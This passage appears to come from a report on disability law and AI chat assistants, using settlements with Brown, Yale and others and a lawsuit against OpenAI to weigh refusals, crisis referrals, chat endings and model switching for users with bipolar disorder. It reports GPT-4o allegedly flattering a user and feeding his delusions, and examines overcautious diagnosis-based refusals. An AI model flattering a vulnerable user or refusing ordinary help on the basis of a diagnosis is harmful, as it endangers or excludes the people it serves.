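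Nott and the university settled on confidential terms in autumn 2006. *University settles Jordan Nott lawsuit* (The GW Hatchet, 2006) reported that the university had denied any wrongdoing. An editorial in the same student newspaper complained that the university had kept its suspension policy and had not reassured students who were now reluctant to use its counselling service. In August 2006, the City University of New York paid $165,000 to a student whom Hunter College had barred from her dormitory after a suicide attempt, and agreed to review its policies.

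Later disputes concerned students who wanted to return from leave. Brown University allegedly made undergraduates on mental health leave stay away for at least two full semesters, even if they met every other condition for returning, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Justice Department found that Brown had violated the part of the ADA that covers businesses open to the public. In 2021 Brown agreed to revise its leave policies and pay students $684,000, according to the Justice Department's *Brown University*, but it denied liability.

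Yale settled a similar lawsuit in August 2023. According to the Bazelon Center's *Elis for Rachael v. Yale University Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet* (2023), Yale decides the length of each medical leave individually and strongly considers the opinion of the student's own doctor or therapist. Students get written reasons and can appeal, and some can study part-time instead of leaving. Yale also agreed to publish how many students take leave and how many it lets return.

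All four disputes ended in settlements, so they do not establish what the law requires. They show what disability lawyers and the government were willing to accept: an individual decision about each student rather than a fixed rule, with reasons and a way to return. An assistant that refuses a user mid-chat usually offers none of these. A full appeal over one refused request would be absurd, but a restriction that lasts for weeks is more like a medical leave, and an operator could reasonably tell the user why it applies and when it will end.

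### British law on treatment and adjustments

Britain's Equality Act has no direct-threat rule and does not limit legitimate aims to the safety of others. An operator facing a section 15 claim for restricting someone in a manic episode can therefore argue that it was protecting the user. A court would ask why a milder restriction would not have worked. Canada's Supreme Court asked insurers a similar question in *Zurich*.

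The Act also requires providers to make reasonable adjustments when their usual practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. This duty fits Lines's grievance better than a ban on exclusion does, because a provider can breach it by treating everyone the same. The University of Bristol did so with Natasha Abrahart, a physics student with severe social anxiety. She died by suicide in 2018 on the day she was due to take part in an oral presentation. A county court found that the university should have adjusted how it assessed her, and the High Court upheld the finding in 2024.

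A British user in Lines's position could argue that a model that readily agrees with users puts people prone to mania at a substantial disadvantage, and that the operator should have made it less willing to endorse delusions. The operator does not have to change the fundamental nature of its service, but contradicting a user who claims to be Jesus would hardly change it. The Act also allows providers to treat disabled people more favourably than others, so they can lawfully give extra help to users who disclose an illness.

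### A diagnosis and a present danger

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Lines complaint turns this into roughly 800,000 people, but 0.07% of the 800 million weekly users it cites is 560,000. It also states that about 3% of American adults have bipolar disorder. Applying both percentages to an invented service with a million users gives:

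- users with bipolar disorder: 0.03 × 1,000,000 = 30,000
- users showing signs in a given week: 0.0007 × 1,000,000 = 700

Even if all 700 users who showed signs of an episode that week had bipolar disorder, they would be 2.3% of the users who have it. If everyone with the disorder disclosed their diagnosis, a rule based on diagnosis would restrict at least 29,300 people who showed no such signs. It would also miss people having a first episode, because they have no diagnosis to disclose.

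Software that tries to detect present danger also makes many mistakes, because danger is rare. Suppose it detects 90% of the 700 users in present danger and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,300. It then flags 630 people correctly and 9,993 wrongly, so about 6% of its flags are correct.

Knowing the diagnosis can improve those odds considerably. Suppose half of the 700 are among the 30,000 users with bipolar disorder, and the software is equally accurate for everyone. A flag is then right 52% of the time for a user with the disorder and 3% of the time for anyone else. The diagnosis is therefore a good reason to take alarming messages more seriously, though not to restrict someone who is asking about a spreadsheet. The complaint seeks roughly this approach when it combines Lines's history with weeks of grandiose claims. Considering the diagnosis in this way is also compatible with individual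 assessment, since it is hard to assess someone individually without considering their medical history.

If an operator acting on the combination gives the user a worse service than it would have without the diagnosis, a British court might see direct discrimination, which a legitimate aim cannot justify. Asking the user an extra question about how they are sleeping would be hard to describe as less favourable treatment.

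An assistant that treated religious devotion as a symptom could also discriminate against believers, since religion is a protected trait in California and Britain. The complaint cites research that finds religious delusions in about 15% to 33% of manic episodes, and argues that "abnormal religious preoccupation", together with other indicators of distress, called for immediate intervention. But many healthy people write that God has called them to do something. Lines's chats contained much better evidence, including his fear that he was deluded and his requests to die.

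### Four ways an assistant can respond

OpenAI told Reuters that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards "real-world support". The complaint includes an example of the change from October 2025, when Lines asked to speak with God and ChatGPT offered to stay with him "spiritually and emotionally" but declined to impersonate a divine being. In September 2025, OpenAI had announced that it would start sending some conversations showing acute distress to a slower reasoning model. Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive chats in August 2025, but told them not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

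Lines's lawsuit seeks to make ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when the user discusses self-harm or suicide methods, which is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's exception. Ending the chat would stop a model from making things worse. It might have helped Lines during the weeks when GPT-4o was feeding his delusions, but it would have helped much less once he had taken the pills. An emergency crew found him only several hours later, after a request for a wellness check, and closing the chat would not have brought them sooner. The complaint cites OpenAI's existing blocks on some requests that raise copyright problems, but these show only that a hard stop is technically possible. An automatic stop would tend to screen out people with depression and bipolar disorder, so under the ADA the operator would have to show that it was necessary. That looks difficult if the assistant could continue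 the conversation and urge the user to call for help.

*Refusing a topic* is easiest to defend when the topic is narrow and the rule applies to everyone. An assistant that never explains suicide methods turns away some novelists and researchers, but the risk is real and the rule does not depend on anyone's diagnosis. Refusing to discuss suicide at all would be much worse because it would exclude people who are grieving or want to talk about their suicidal thoughts.

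*Adding crisis information* burdens the user little if the assistant also answers the question. The ADA regulations let a business refer a disabled person elsewhere for treatment or services outside its specialty, as long as it would refer a non-disabled person who needed the same thing. An assistant that offers no therapy can therefore direct a suicidal user to a crisis line, but it could not use this rule to avoid helping with a tax form. The small burden matters when only 6% of flags are right. By the formula used earlier for age prediction, acting on such a flag is worthwhile if failing to help a person in danger is at least sixteen times as bad as bothering a person who is not. A phone number below an answer could easily meet that condition. Ending the chat might not be worthwhile at any ratio, because the formula applies only if the response helps the person in danger.

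*Moving the user to a more cautious model* is acceptable if that model is better at handling a crisis and the user returns to the ordinary one afterwards. Moving them permanently because of a stored diagnosis is a problem. The ADA generally prohibits giving disabled people a separate service unless it is necessary to serve them as effectively as others, and even then they may choose the ordinary service. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can leave the teen version by proving their age, but a person with bipolar disorder cannot prove that they will never have another episode.

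There is little evidence on whether these responses help. *Beyond the Single Turn* reports opinions of referrals but does not show what happened to people afterwards. The complaint cites an OpenAI evaluation in which a model newer than the one Lines used behaved as intended in only 27% of challenging mental health conversations. Because the evaluation used deliberately hard conversations and a different model, it does not support the complaint's inference that GPT-4o was probably failing in about 73% of critical interactions. Such scores also measure whether a reply matches what the company wants, not whether the user is safer. OpenAI could learn more by comparing differently worded crisis messages and counting how many people contact a helpline after each one.

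OpenAI has conceded that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. This is a serious weakness for users like Lines, whose conversations lasted for weeks.

### Paternalism and honesty

*Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* recounts John Stuart Mill's view that preventing harm to others can justify coercion, but a person's own good cannot. But in *On Liberty*, Mill made an exception: he would let a stranger seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because the person does not want to fall into the river. He thought a warning should normally be enough, unless the person was a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

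Mania is a fairly clear example of a state that impairs someone's reasoning, but bipolar disorder is not, since people who have it can think properly most of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Public Health Ethics*, defenders of a milder kind of paternalism require a compelling reason to believe that someone's rationality is impaired, beyond ordinary ignorance or weakness of will. A message from someone who has not slept for four days and wants to give away their savings might supply that reason, but a diagnosis mentioned in passing does not.

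Much of the help Lines needed would not have been paternalistic. He told GPT-4o he was afraid he was deluded, and it flattered him. An honest answer would have shown more respect for his judgment. Contradicting a user leaves them free to disagree, so it needs far less justification than refusing them.

Restrictions can also discourage people from revealing that they are ill. Rachael Shaw-Rosenbaum, a first-year student at Yale, died by suicide in 2021 after worrying that the university might force her to withdraw because of her mental health, according to Times Higher Education's *Yale lawsuit signals US struggles on mental health exclusions*. Nobody can know whether a different policy would have saved her, but a student who fears being forced to withdraw has an obvious reason to hide how ill she is, as does a user who has learned that using the word "bipolar" leads to refusals. If a strict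 response halves the number of people in danger who speak up, it must do twice as much good for each person who still does to achieve the same total benefit.

Users also miss useful advice if an assistant ignores their health altogether. Someone who takes lithium and asks about painkillers should hear that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood. Someone with bipolar disorder who plans to work through the night should hear that losing sleep can set off mania. These answers differ from those other users get because the facts differ, and they leave the decision to the user. They are unlike the stereotyped advice to autistic users that Wohn and colleagues recorded.

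Operators have a legal reason to be wary of such answers. Lines also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, partly because ChatGPT commented on his nerve pain and medication. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT's advice to a man on treatment for his mental health struggles broke California law. If courts accept these claims broadly, cautious operators will have their chatbots say less to anyone who mentions an illness, including the person who needs the warning about ibuprofen. A narrower rule against posing as a clinician or encouraging someone to drop their treatment would still allow that warning.

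The hardest question about tailoring is what an assistant should remember. ChatGPT's memory was on by default, and Lines alleges that ChatGPT stored his diagnosis and used it to build intimacy with him. The same memory could have helped ChatGPT recognise an episode. OpenAI could ask users who disclose an illness whether to remember it and for what purpose. Users could also choose, while they are well, what the assistant should do if they start to sound manic.
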